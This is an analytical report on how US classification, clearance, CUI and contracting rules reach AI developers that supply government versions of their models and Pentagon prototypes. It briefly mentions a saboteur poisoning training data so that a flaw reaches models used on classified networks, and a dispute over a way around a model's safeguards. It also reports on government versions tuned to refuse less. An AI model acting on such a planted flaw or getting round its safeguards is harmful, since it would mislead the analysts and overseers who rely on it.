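Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees and a Top Secret facility clearance. Eighty employees hold Top Secret clearances. Some of them install models at government sites, while others study classified test results in the company's only SCIF, which is in its Washington office. The company trains its models in ordinary commercial data centers.

Its DD Form 254 would list the SCIF and the government sites in item 8, mark compartmented intelligence in item 10, and check box 11c because staff produce classified reports. The clearance rules would then divide the company roughly as follows. This illustration omits rules from other sources, such as those for CUI.

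| | Under the clearance rules | Outside them |
|---|---|---|
| People | The 80 cleared employees, including the senior manager, the facility security officer and the head of the insider threat program | The other 4,920 employees, including most of the researchers who train the models |
| Rooms | The SCIF, and government sites where staff follow the host's procedures | Other offices, laboratories and commercial data centers |
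| Networks | Classified computers in the SCIF and their approved connections to government networks | The corporate network, the training clusters and the servers for ordinary customers |
| Files | Classified prompts, test results and reports, and any notes that reveal their contents; a delivered copy on a classified system | The commercial copy, ordinary training data, source code and customer records |

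The cleared employees make up 1.6% of the workforce. Hiring more of them takes more than money, because clearances normally require US citizenship and, as SpaceX told investors, much of the advanced engineering talent is international.

An accident can bring a company's ordinary systems under the rules for classified information. If an engineer leaves the SCIF and types a classified prompt into the company's ordinary bug tracker, the prompt remains classified. The company must then report the breach and contain it, both on the unapproved network and in any backups that copied the entry.

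Clearances also give the commercial weights some indirect protection. Suppose 300 employees can reach those weights, and 20 of them have clearances. The government has investigated those 20, and they must report certain foreign contacts and travel. The insider threat program might detect that one of them is in financial trouble or under pressure from a foreign agent. But the other 280 have the same access without any government vetting, and a foreign intelligence service could approach one of them instead.

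A DCSA inspector could search a cabinet in this company's training laboratory for misplaced classified papers. If the inspector found only an unencrypted drive holding the company's newest commercial model, storing it there would not break the clearance rules.

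## 2025: model versions made for government

All four developers began offering products labeled for government in 2025: ChatGPT Gov in January, Claude Gov in June, xAI for Government in July and Gemini for Government in August. The label can mean three different things.

A government version of a model is often the commercial model running in a more secure place. In those cases, the weights are identical to the ones ordinary customers use, and only the data center, the network and the list of permitted users change.

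A developer can also keep the same weights and change the model's instructions or filters. Commercial models usually receive hidden instructions before the user's first question, and many run alongside filters that block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic developed one such filter, a nuclear risk classifier, with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. For an intelligence agency, a developer could write instructions explaining that users may handle secret documents, or turn off a filter that would block their work.

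Further training, or fine-tuning, changes a model most deeply and can add abilities that instructions cannot, such as a better command of a dialect the model handles poorly.

The companies' announcements are often vague about which of these they are selling. The table lists what each has disclosed.

| Offering | Announced in 2025 | Customers | Highest security level | Host | Disclosed difference from the commercial product |
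|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Gov | January 28 | US government agencies | IL5, if the agency obtains approval | Microsoft Azure | Same GPT-4o model, with the application in the agency's own cloud account |
| OpenAI for Government | June 16 | Federal, state and local governments | None given for custom models | None named for custom models | Custom national security models for some customers |
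| Claude Gov | Early June | National security agencies | Top Secret, according to an unnamed source | Amazon Web Services | Fewer refusals over classified material; better with intelligence documents, languages and cybersecurity data |
| xAI for Government | July 14 | Federal, state, local and national security customers | Classified use promised "soon" | None named | Custom models for specific customers |
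| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | May 28 | Defense and intelligence agencies | Top Secret | Google | Isolated hardware |
| Gemini for Government | August 21 | Federal agencies | FedRAMP High | Google | Government pricing and security features |

### ChatGPT Gov and OpenAI for Government

ChatGPT Gov is the clearest case of ordinary weights in an approved cloud. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), an agency installs the application in its own Azure account, where it uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. OpenAI calls this self-hosting. The agency hosts the application and its saved conversations but does not receive the weights as files. Employees get many of the features of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, and OpenAI's ordinary usage policies apply. OpenAI announced no change in how the model behaves.

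The advantage was mostly administrative, because OpenAI expected agencies to approve the tool for sensitive data faster if they controlled the installation themselves. Felipe Millon, who led OpenAI's federal sales, told reporters that government employees would be using it within a month, according to IT Brew (2025). The first customers were the Space Force and the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers, hastening the public sector AI* (June 2025).

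When ChatGPT Gov launched, OpenAI was only "evaluating" whether to extend it to Azure's classified regions. On April 16, Microsoft (2025) announced that DISA had authorized Azure OpenAI Service at IL6, which let agencies use OpenAI's models on Secret systems through Microsoft. This authorization did not cover the ChatGPT Gov application. Microsoft also said the service was now authorized at every US classification level, which means Microsoft had obtained the top-secret accreditation that its isolated GPT-4 service lacked in May 2024.

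In June, OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Government, which put ChatGPT Gov and its existing government partnerships under one name. It also added "custom models for national security, offered on a limited basis." OpenAI did not say whether it would customize these models through instructions or further training, or name any agency that had one. Its first partnership under the new name was a Defense Department pilot for administrative work and cyber defense, which did not obviously need a custom model.

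### Claude Gov

Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced Claude Gov, a custom set of models that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had already deployed. It says access is limited to people working in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* cites a person familiar with the product, who said it could run at Top Secret. The 2024 partnership with Palantir established only that Claude was available at Secret, a lower level.

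Claude Gov refuses less often than Anthropic's standard models when it encounters classified information. Outside government, a document marked Secret in a chat window may well be a leak, so a model has some reason not to help with it. An analyst on a classified network handles such documents all day, and the same caution would make the model useless for ordinary work. Anthropic also claimed that Claude Gov understands intelligence and defense documents better, is more proficient in important languages and dialects, and interprets cybersecurity data better.

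Anthropic did not disclose how it made these changes. New instructions alone could explain much of the drop in refusals, but the language improvements are harder to explain that way because instructions do not teach a model a dialect. This and Anthropic's description of the models as custom-built make further training the most likely explanation, although the company published no test results comparing Claude Gov with commercial Claude. It said only that Claude Gov had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. Some of the results presumably differed, since Claude Gov was designed to refuse less.

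Anthropic was more explicit about its plans when it announced its Defense Department agreement in July, promising prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data." Fine-tuning means further training, but the data need not be classified, and a planned prototype doesn't show how Anthropic built the models already in use.

Claude Gov is easily confused with Claude for Government, an application for sensitive but unclassified work. Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* lists the application at FedRAMP High and lists Claude Gov separately, for classified environments on Amazon's cloud. Agencies can also connect their own software to Claude through Amazon or Google at up to IL5. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), the government's central purchasing agency, announced a deal for Claude for Government covering all three branches of government. Buying the application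 did not by itself give an agency access to Claude Gov, which refuses fewer requests.

### xAI and Google

xAI's offering was largely a promise about classified work. The suite that xAI (2025) announced, at first under the name Grok for Government, included its commercial Grok 4 model and its search tools. Selected customers could also get custom models for national security or "critical science", and engineers with government clearances would help to install them. xAI did not name a host for its classified service or describe any change in Grok's behavior. The engineers' personal clearances also do not establish that xAI itself had a facility clearance.

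Buying Grok for ordinary office work was much simpler. In September, GSA agreed to a price of $0.42 per organization through March 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025).

Gemini for Government (Dahut, 2025), one of Google's two separate offerings, was a package sold to federal agencies through GSA. It came with access management, threat detection and privacy controls (GSA, 2025). A Google spokesperson told FedScoop that the individual features had FedRAMP High authorization, which covers unclassified data. These are protections around a commercial model, and Google did not present Gemini for Government as a model trained for government use.

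Classified work required Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud that can run without an outside connection. Palmer (2025), in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance achieve DoD Impact Level*, announced its IL6 authorization and wrote that Gemini was "available now at IL6 and TS" (Top Secret). Google could run the system in its own guarded data centers or at a military site. It also sold a portable appliance for use in the field, but Palmer listed only narrower AI functions for it, such as translation and speech recognition.

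Palmer's statement seems to conflict with Axios' report in early 2026 that the military had Gemini only on unclassified systems. Both could be true if Google had an authorized platform with Gemini on it but no Defense Department customer had begun using the model there. Intelligence agencies may have been using it, since Axios' report was about the military. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) dates the general release to August 27, after Palmer's announcement.

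Google Cloud lets customers buy the Nvidia hardware and run Gemini on their own premises, where their staff have physical access to the computers that hold the weights. Any developer whose model runs on someone else's machines faces this problem. Google and Nvidia address it with confidential computing. The chips keep data in protected memory while they work on it, so even the machine's administrator cannot simply read it. Before releasing the key that decrypts the model, the model's owner can require a signed report from the hardware confirming that it is running approved software.

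Enterprise AI World's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Bring Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises* describes this as keeping the customer's prompts private and protecting the model's owner against unauthorized access or tampering. It is one of the few public descriptions of a technical safeguard for a developer's weights on a customer's hardware. But it comes from a commercial product launch, and Palmer's announcement of the IL6 authorization does not mention confidential computing. The method also depends on the chips having no flaw that a skilled attacker with physical access could exploit.

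### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

OpenAI went furthest in handing over a model at Los Alamos. Under the January 2025 agreement, OpenAI would work with Microsoft to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer, which the laboratory would then move to a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share the machine. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, so the laboratory could run the model without renting computers from a cloud company.

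It is unclear whether Venado was already on a classified network when the o3 weights arrived in briefcases in May. In mid-May, Los Alamos National Laboratory described Venado as moving to a classified network, and associate director Mark Chadwick attributed the speed of the move to the pace of innovation in AI. Keating's report for Vox puts the move in August, after a period of general scientific research. The laboratory may have started the move in May and finished it by August, in which case o3 may have spent its first weeks at Los Alamos on an unclassified machine. By August 28 it was certainly running on the classified network, although the laboratory did not give the network's classification level. The Defense Department's impact levels don't help determine it, because they grade cloud services and Venado is an Energy Department supercomputer.

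Armed guards and locked cases protected the weights from robbery in transit. Keating does not report who employed the guards or whether OpenAI had encrypted the files. Encryption would have mattered more if a case had gone missing. NISPOM does not require an armed escort for unclassified files such as commercial weights, so OpenAI and the laboratory evidently wanted more protection for this copy than the clearance rules required.

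Scientists at the three laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. Livermore is in California, so the closed system must extend well beyond the building that houses Venado. Copying the weights would require administrative control of the machine, and the public accounts do not identify who has that control.

OpenAI kept a role in deciding what the model was for. In nuclear security work, it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. This could let OpenAI object to a proposed project, but the company did not claim that its staff could read the prompts.

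The work is highly sensitive. Los Alamos National Laboratory listed the aging of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats among the planned subjects. Keating also mentions weapons research and describes the records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests as training data for AI, but he does not report that anyone trained o3 on them. The laboratory called the model simply "OpenAI's latest o3 reasoning model", so it probably received the commercial weights unchanged.

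The move to the classified network cut off several scientific projects that had been using Venado. Los Alamos therefore planned two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. Demand for o3 was strong, and Gary Grider, who directs the laboratory's high-performance computing, told Keating he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it." By the fall of 2026, the laboratory was reporting increased use of the models on Venado.

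### Claude at Lawrence Livermore

On July 9, 2025, Anthropic announced that about 10,000 scientists and other staff at Livermore would get Claude for Enterprise, the product it sells to companies. The agreement involved no delivery of model weights. It followed a pilot and a March event that introduced thousands of the laboratory's scientists to the technology, according to FedScoop.

Claude for Enterprise runs on servers outside the Livermore laboratory, so the laboratory had no model files to guard. Giving 10,000 people access to the service did not change how many people could access the model's weights.

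The expanded deployment of Claude at Lawrence Livermore appears to have been unclassified, so weapons designers could use it to discuss published research but not classified warhead information. Washington Technology's *Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore* (2025) included nuclear deterrence among the fields in which staff would use Claude, but much deterrence research, for instance on materials or computing methods, is unclassified. Livermore was also due to move to a FedRAMP High service later, and even that standard does not permit classified data.

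The laboratories also had their own tools. Sandia gave its employees a chatbot for sensitive unclassified questions in May 2024, a year before o3 reached Venado (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025). A scientist at one of these laboratories could therefore use AI at work every day without using the classified copy.

### Security of the parent model

A government version restricts where a model runs and who may use it. These restrictions protect the agency's prompts and documents, make the delivered copy hard to steal, and can reduce misuse. The public cannot sign up for Claude Gov, so Anthropic could relax the model's refusals for cleared analysts without relaxing them for everyone.

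These restrictions do not cover the parent model, which the developer still sells and runs on its commercial servers. For ChatGPT Gov and the o3 installation, the parent and the government version appear to have the same weights. A foreign intelligence service that wanted o3's weights could try to steal them from the ordinary data centers where OpenAI served the model to paying customers. The copy on Venado, at a nuclear weapons laboratory, was an additional target, though probably the hardest one.

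Special instructions and filters make little difference to this, because a thief can discard them.

Someone who stole commercial Claude would not automatically get the knowledge of intelligence documents that Claude Gov gained from further training, although they could fine-tune the stolen model on their own material. But if a developer trains a government version using only unclassified data, the clearance rules do not require it to do that work in a cleared building, and it may keep a copy on its commercial systems. Anthropic has not disclosed where it trained Claude Gov or where it stores the original copy.

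Sabotage is a danger as well as theft. A government version inherits most of its behavior from its parent model, including any flaw that someone deliberately put there. A saboteur without a clearance could tamper with the training data in a commercial data center and so affect the model that an intelligence analyst later uses on a Top Secret network.

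## July 2025: the Pentagon's prototype agreements and their security terms

On July 14, 2025, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with all four developers, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies were to build prototypes of "agentic AI workflows", in which a model works through a task of several steps. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the department did not specify which missions the work would support. According to DefenseScoop, CDAO was not fully open about whether and how it had vetted the four models before making the awards.

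### The ceiling and the money committed

A ceiling is the most the government can pay under an agreement without raising the limit, though it can spend far less. An obligation is the amount it has legally committed. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), which covers OpenAI, and *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), which covers the other three companies, list an obligation of $1,999,998 per company at award. The four ceilings totaled $800 million, and the four obligations totaled just under $8 million.

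Nine months later, the amount committed to OpenAI had risen by one dollar. *HQ08832590012*, the agreement's record in the contract database HigherGov, shows $1,999,999 committed as of March 31, 2026. The end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. A less publicized agreement for AI training with U.S. Cyber Command, signed in October 2025, committed $3.5 million to OpenAI immediately, according to HigherGov. The department can also pay for a company's models through other contracts, so these figures don't measure all its spending on OpenAI.

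The companies' publicity sometimes blurred the difference. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) used the full figure in its headline and mentioned only in the text that it was a ceiling.

| Developer | Company that signed | Date of notice | Committed at award | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | June 16, 2025 | $1,999,998 | June 2027, after an extension |
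| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | July 14, 2025 | $1,999,998 | July 2027 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | July 14, 2025 | $1,999,998 | July 2026, as estimated at award |
| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC | July 14, 2025 | $1,999,998 | July 2027 |

The end dates for Anthropic and xAI come from two more database records, HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* and *HQ08832590015*, both last updated in August 2025. AIQ Phase is evidently xAI's contracting company, because CDAO named xAI as the fourth winner and the notice lists no other candidate.

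The second column matters for security because a contract binds the company that signs it. Anthropic signed in its own name, but OpenAI and Google used companies set up for government business. If a parent trains the model and keeps the commercial copy, its subsidiary's promise about how weights are stored is useful only if the subsidiary can make the parent comply. The small sums also gave the department little financial leverage to ask a large developer to protect its training clusters against a foreign intelligence service, because that would cost far more than $2 million.

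### What the companies agreed to do

The public learned little about the terms for more than a year. In July 2026 Senator Warren's office (2026) complained to the department that it had released "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics." The journalist Jack Poulson reported that agreements of this type are exempt from disclosure on the government's spending website. In September, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract papers the outlet had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

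All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The possible uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The contracts also included plans to refine the models repeatedly for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

Each agreement includes a provision for the department and the company to share information with each other. The department could give the companies datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on its missions and on threats to them, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on the department's AI strategy, brief officials on how their newest models performed, and predict how the technology would develop. Google was also to brief the department on how adversaries use AI. Some briefings would be classified.

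The companies' engineers and policy staff would take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would respond to an imagined crisis. Google would lead seminars on responsible AI.

The agreements also call for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which developers try to foresee dangers from their next models. The stated aim is to help the department avoid a "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that giving developers this role creates a conflict of interest, and that the forecasts published so far offer little evidence and favor risks that suit the companies. Her objection is a good reason to have someone else check the forecasts but a weaker reason to drop them, because a developer knows things about an unreleased model that no outsider can yet test.

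The exchange also shows that whether information counts as CUI can depend on who holds it. Suppose a developer gives CDAO a confidential report on an unreleased model. Federal law forbids officials to disclose companies' trade secrets, so CDAO's copy could count as CUI and need protection as such. The developer's own copy would not be CUI, because it did not come from the government.

### Redactions and a disputed draft

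The government blacked out large parts of the papers. Later versions of the agreements added items for the companies to deliver, but the government redacted the descriptions of those items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of the OpenAI amendment of February 27, 2026, which extended the work to classified networks.

One released document may never have been in force. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes an earlier modification that required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was a draft, that it had rejected this language, and that the signed version did not contain it.

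The lawsuit had asked only for final documents, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the modification was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and wrote days later that it was not final. A separate paper shows that OpenAI and the government agreed to some version of the modification on February 6. Both parties now give the same account, and it may well be right. But when The Intercept published its article, the department had not released the correct text, so outsiders could not compare the two versions. The episode is also a reason for caution about other details in the 400 pages.

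### Which rules apply to an other transaction agreement

The department made each award as an other transaction agreement for a prototype rather than an ordinary procurement contract. Congress created this type of agreement to attract companies that avoid defense work because of its paperwork. The government may use one if, for example, a company from outside the traditional defense industry plays a significant part, and the database records for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI list this as the basis. If officials chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, they can move to production without a new competition, so a $2 million experiment can lead to a much larger deployment.

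Ordinary contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and the department's supplement to it (DFARS), which together prescribe hundreds of standard clauses. Many of these go into a contract whether or not the parties discuss them. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope's legal analysis of how the department acquires rights in AI, points out that other transaction agreements need not contain any of them. Trope gives an example that bears on control of a model. The standard disputes clause requires a contractor to keep working while it argues with the government, but a developer under an other transaction agreement has that duty only if it agreed to it.

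The security rules differ in how they reach such an agreement.

| Rule | When it applies | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| NISPOM | Automatically, if the work requires access to classified information | Classified information in the company's hands |
| Export control law | Automatically | Controlled technical data, against release to foreign persons |
| Cloud authorization and authority to operate | Before the department puts its data on a system | The department's data and missions |
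| DFARS clause on safeguarding CUI, with NIST SP 800-171 | If the parties write it in | CUI on the company's unclassified systems |
| CMMC | If the parties write it in | The same information, with an outside check at the higher levels |
| A standard defense clause on securing commercial weights | Never, because none existed in July 2025 | |

NISPOM applies automatically because it covers every kind of agreement that involves classified access, so a developer cannot use a flexible contract to avoid clearances for its classified briefings.

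Under the government-wide rule for CUI, an agency that shares CUI with a company is supposed to include handling requirements in the agreement and use NIST SP 800-171 as the standard for the company's systems. The Intercept did not report whether the four agreements have such terms. They probably do, because the companies were to receive sensitive datasets and plans.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, describes the wider pattern as "regulation by contract" in the university's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). The Pentagon and technology companies increasingly settle the rules for military AI between themselves, and legislators and regulators have a smaller role. Tillipman is concerned with surveillance, weapons and intelligence, but security rules are increasingly set the same way.

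Pressure inside the department has mostly been to reduce requirements. Its January 2026 AI strategy set up a "barrier removal" team that can waive requirements not set by statute, according to LexBlog. Many contract security terms come from regulations and department policy, so the team could waive them.

### Safeguarding CUI

Defense contracts normally carry a clause called DFARS 252.204-7012. It protects "covered defense information", which is roughly CUI that the department supplies for a contract or that the contractor collects or develops while performing it. The clause applies to any unclassified contractor system that stores, processes or transmits this information. The contractor must secure the system to the NIST standard, report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and keep images of the affected computers for 90 days so investigators can examine them. It must also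 pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle the information.

The standard is National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Special Publication 800-171. The department uses its second revision, which has 110 requirements in 14 groups. For instance, a company must give each employee only the access the job needs, require a second proof of identity besides a password, log what users do, and wipe disks before throwing them away. The standard is meant to protect CUI in nonfederal systems, and it applies only to the parts of a company's network that handle CUI or protect the parts that do. NIST expressly allows a company to keep CUI on a separate network so that the standard doesn't apply to the rest of its systems.

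Suppose the department sends a developer 5,000 test questions about military supply routes, marked as CUI. The developer puts them on a small separate network, where 12 employees use them to test a model. The 110 requirements apply to that network but not to the data centers where the developer trains its next model and serves its customers. If someone steals the questions, the developer must tell the department within three days. The clause does not normally require a report if someone steals the weights of the developer's best commercial model from a server with no CUI on it.

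Fine-tuning can bring a model's weights under the clause. If the developer trains a model on the 5,000 questions, the training computers process CUI, so the clause covers them and any weights stored on them. The fine-tuned weights may also be CUI themselves, because a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, and the clause covers information developed for the contract if it falls into a CUI category. This could have happened under Anthropic's agreement, because the company planned to fine-tune prototypes on the department's data.

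Even so, the developer can keep its main training cluster outside the clause by copying the starting weights into an approved government cloud and fine-tuning them there.

For years contractors largely vouched for their own compliance with the NIST standard, so the department designed CMMC, its cybersecurity certification scheme, to check them. At Level 1, a company assesses itself against 15 basic requirements for protecting ordinary nonpublic contract information. Level 2 covers CUI and uses the NIST standard's 110 requirements, and in many cases an independent assessor checks compliance every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements to protect against the most capable attackers, and a government team assesses compliance.

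The four developers signed before the department began putting CMMC into new contracts on November 10, 2025. The department is phasing it in over three years. If a developer later obtained a Level 2 certificate, it would show that the systems the developer uses for CUI met the standard. It would not cover the developer's other systems, including any that hold its commercial model weights.

Applying the same controls to commercial weights would limit how many people have access, and the logs might reveal a large copy leaving the network. But NIST wrote the 110 requirements mainly to keep information confidential, and they do little against a saboteur who corrupts training data. They were also not meant to stop the best-equipped foreign intelligence services, which is why Level 3 exists. Congress later told the department to develop security requirements specifically for AI in Section 1513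 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026.

### Licenses and rights in the weights

The department mostly buys licenses to use commercial models. The developer still owns the model under such a license, even when a copy of the weights is installed on a government or contractor system on a classified network.

Under DFARS, the department normally accepts the license that a seller of commercial software offers the public, unless it conflicts with federal law or fails to meet the department's needs. For software made specially for the military, the government's rights depend on who paid for development. If the government paid for all of it, it can use the software however it likes and give it to others. If both sides paid, the government gets broad rights for government purposes, and if only the company paid, the government's rights are narrow. These rules don't bind the parties to an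 other transaction agreement, who can negotiate their own, but both sides know them and may start from them.

The reasoning behind traditional procurement fits frontier models badly. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2022), a George Mason University paper on data licensing, explains that the department ordinarily funds at least part of the software and so expects a license that will keep it from depending on one vendor. Frontier developers built their base models with private money, so a $2 million commitment for a prototype gives the department a weak claim to a model that cost far more to train.

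Fine-tuning creates another difficulty because DFARS assigns rights separately to each separable part of a program. With ordinary software, the government might pay for one module and get broad rights in it while the company keeps the rest. Full fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so the part the government paid for can't be separated. Developers can avoid this by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights, without changing the base model. The department could then own or control the adapter without getting the base model, although it could not use the adapter without the base model.

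*Understanding and Leveraging Data Rights in DoD Acquisitions*, an official brochure, warns that the standard clauses do not require a company to deliver its software, even when the government has broad rights to it, so each contract has to specify what the company must hand over. Under the policy quoted in the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*, officials should seek only the deliverables and license rights that a program needs, taking cost and competition into account, and an office that only wants answers from a chatbot does not need the model's weights.

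In August 2025, a month after announcing the four agreements, the department published guidance on intellectual property in AI programs. Under the guidance, officials who plan to retrain a model or move it to other platforms should consider how to secure rights to training data, weights and documentation. The guidance also warns that these plans are more complicated if a developer sells AI as a service. The possible goals it lists include maintaining a system without depending on its contractor and letting the government or other companies modify it. It also lists using commercial technology and protecting what companies have developed privately, which work against the first two goals.

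Trope reads the guidance as a sign that the department wants control. He counts nine references to retraining in 15 pages and points to a passage that links possession of the weights to the "ability to modify the model's behavior." He argues that the guidance does not address who would do the retraining, and he expects that many developers would refuse to bid if the department demanded freedom to retrain their models as it chose. He is right that the omission invites disputes, since a department that can retrain a model may be able to remove the developer's limits. But the guidance sets out what officials should settle in negotiations and does not make acquiring weights the normal practice. The policy of buying only what a program needs still favors a simple license for most uses of a commercial model.

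The passages on weights concern what the department may need to obtain or change. How the developer guards its own copy is ordinarily left to the developer as owner. Trade secret law gives it a reason to protect the weights, because a company can lose legal protection if it fails to take reasonable measures to keep the secret. But a court would normally consider those measures only after a theft, when the company sued the thief. If the department wanted to inspect them beforehand, it would have to negotiate that right in the agreement.

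## Why classification rules stop short of commercial weights

By the end of 2025, all four developers held Defense Department agreements, and Claude and o3 were running on classified networks. Yet none of the four had to treat its main commercial models as classified. The main reason is that the government can legally classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. A model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers meets none of these conditions. Moving commercial models into classified facilities would also be impractical, because the developer would lose many of its researchers and nearly all of its customers.

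### The legal test

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets an official classify information for the first time only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The official has the authority to make original classification decisions.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or controls it.
3. The information falls into at least one of eight categories.
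4. The official determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Suppose a developer trains a model on public web pages, licensed books and text generated by its older models. Investors pay for the work, and the company plans to sell access to the public.

The President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials to whom they have delegated the power in writing can all classify information, so finding someone with the authority would be easy. But a model is not classified until one of them acts. The developer's own security officer cannot classify it, however dangerous it seems.

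The model probably also fits one of the order's categories. One covers "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", and another covers the development of weapons of mass destruction. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software has an obvious connection to national security. The order excludes basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security, but that exclusion is more likely to cover a paper on mathematics than the weights of a model skilled at hacking.

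Whether stolen weights would cause damage is more debatable. A foreign government could train away the model's refusals and use it for cyberattacks, a harm an official could describe. The official would also have to consider what the thief could get elsewhere. In June 2026 Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the abilities that worried the government were widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic was defending its product, and the dispute was about a way around the model's safeguards rather than theft of its weights. But an official who wanted to classify a model would have to answer the same argument, because the executive order forbids classification when there is significant doubt about the need for it.

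The commercial model clearly fails the condition about the government's claim to the information. The developer owns the weights, and its employees produced them for the market. An agency that later buys a license is one customer among many. A defense company's design for a stealth aircraft is different because the company produces it for the government, which commissions the aircraft.

The remaining criterion is control, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting and Definitions* defines as the authority of the agency that originates information, or its successor, to regulate access to it. No agency originated the weights, and none decides which of the developer's employees may open the files.

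An official cannot waive this condition, however great the danger. The condition also appears in the executive order's definition of "information", so no part of the order covers material to which the government has no such claim.

Classification would also suit AI models poorly because they become outdated so quickly. An official who classifies information must set a date or event for declassification, and the default is ten years if no earlier one is suitable. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) estimated that in early 2026 top companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public ones.

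Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, reflects the same boundary. It set up a voluntary scheme for the government to test powerful models before release. As the law firm Paul Weiss explains, the benchmarks will be classified, and a model that meets them becomes a "covered frontier model." The government can classify the benchmarks because it produces them, but the models remain unclassified even if testing reveals dangerous abilities.

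### What contractors develop on their own

NISPOM covers classified information that contractors develop as well as what the government discloses to them. *§ 117.13 Classification* in the Code of Federal Regulations has separate provisions for unsolicited proposals and anything else a contractor originates outside a classified contract. Those provisions seem to apply to a model that a company trains outside such a contract, even if the company has a facility clearance.

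Such information can be classified only if it incorporates classified information that the government previously gave the contractor. The government must also own at least part of it, have produced it or had it produced, or control it. Ordinary commercial weights meet neither condition. The first condition goes beyond the executive order, which does not require new information to contain information that is already classified.

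Most classified documents get their status from earlier ones. A contractor's employee who summarizes a Secret report has to mark the summary Secret, which is called derivative classification. A model trained on public and licensed text has no classified source to take a marking from. Training on classified material would change this, and the Defense Department considered such training in 2026.

A cleared employee could carry classified information into a commercial model. Suppose a researcher reads classified test results in a SCIF, then trains the commercial model to refuse questions about five particular chemicals. If the list of chemicals is classified, the model's refusals might reveal it. The researcher may have broken the rules by using the list on an unclassified system, and the company would have to contain the leak, but the rest of the model would still be its private work.

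If a contractor believes that information it developed may or should be classified, NISPOM also requires the contractor to protect the information as though it were classified, mark it to show that a decision is pending, and submit it to an interested agency. Under the executive order, the agency then has 30 days to decide.

The rule works well for a report that a company can lock in a safe, but applying it to a commercial model would be drastic. Read literally, it would require a cleared developer to take its new model off ordinary servers while the agency decided whether to classify it. Under the same provision, however, only information with the required government connection can be classified, so a developer's lawyers would have good reason to advise that the duty never arises.

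Other agencies have faced the same problem with private proposals. A NASA regulation covers a proposal that the agency declines to support but would want to classify "if it were under Government jurisdiction." NASA is to tell the contractor why the information needs protection, identify which agency might have an interest, and instruct the contractor to protect the proposal while that agency gives an advisory opinion, which is much weaker than an order classifying the information as Secret.

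### Two copies of one file

Classification applies to information rather than to a particular disk. The copy of a model delivered to the government contains the same numbers in the same order as the commercial copy. An operator could confirm this by comparing the two copies' checksums, which are short strings computed from a file's contents. So if the weights were Secret on the government's network, they would also be Secret in the developer's commercial data center.

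The delivered copy is therefore best understood as an unclassified file inside a classified system. NISPOM treats email similarly. If someone sends a classified attachment over a classified system, but the body of the message contains no classified information, the message itself is not a derivatively classified document.

The delivered copy still gets strong protection, because the disks that hold it may also hold secret prompts, documents and logs, and the operator has to guard everything on them. In practice, operators treat whatever comes off a classified system as classified until a trained reviewer approves its release. A reviewer can't read a trillion bytes of numbers the way they would read a two-page memo, and would probably have to rely on the checksum. Releasing the copy is rarely useful, because the developer already has the original.

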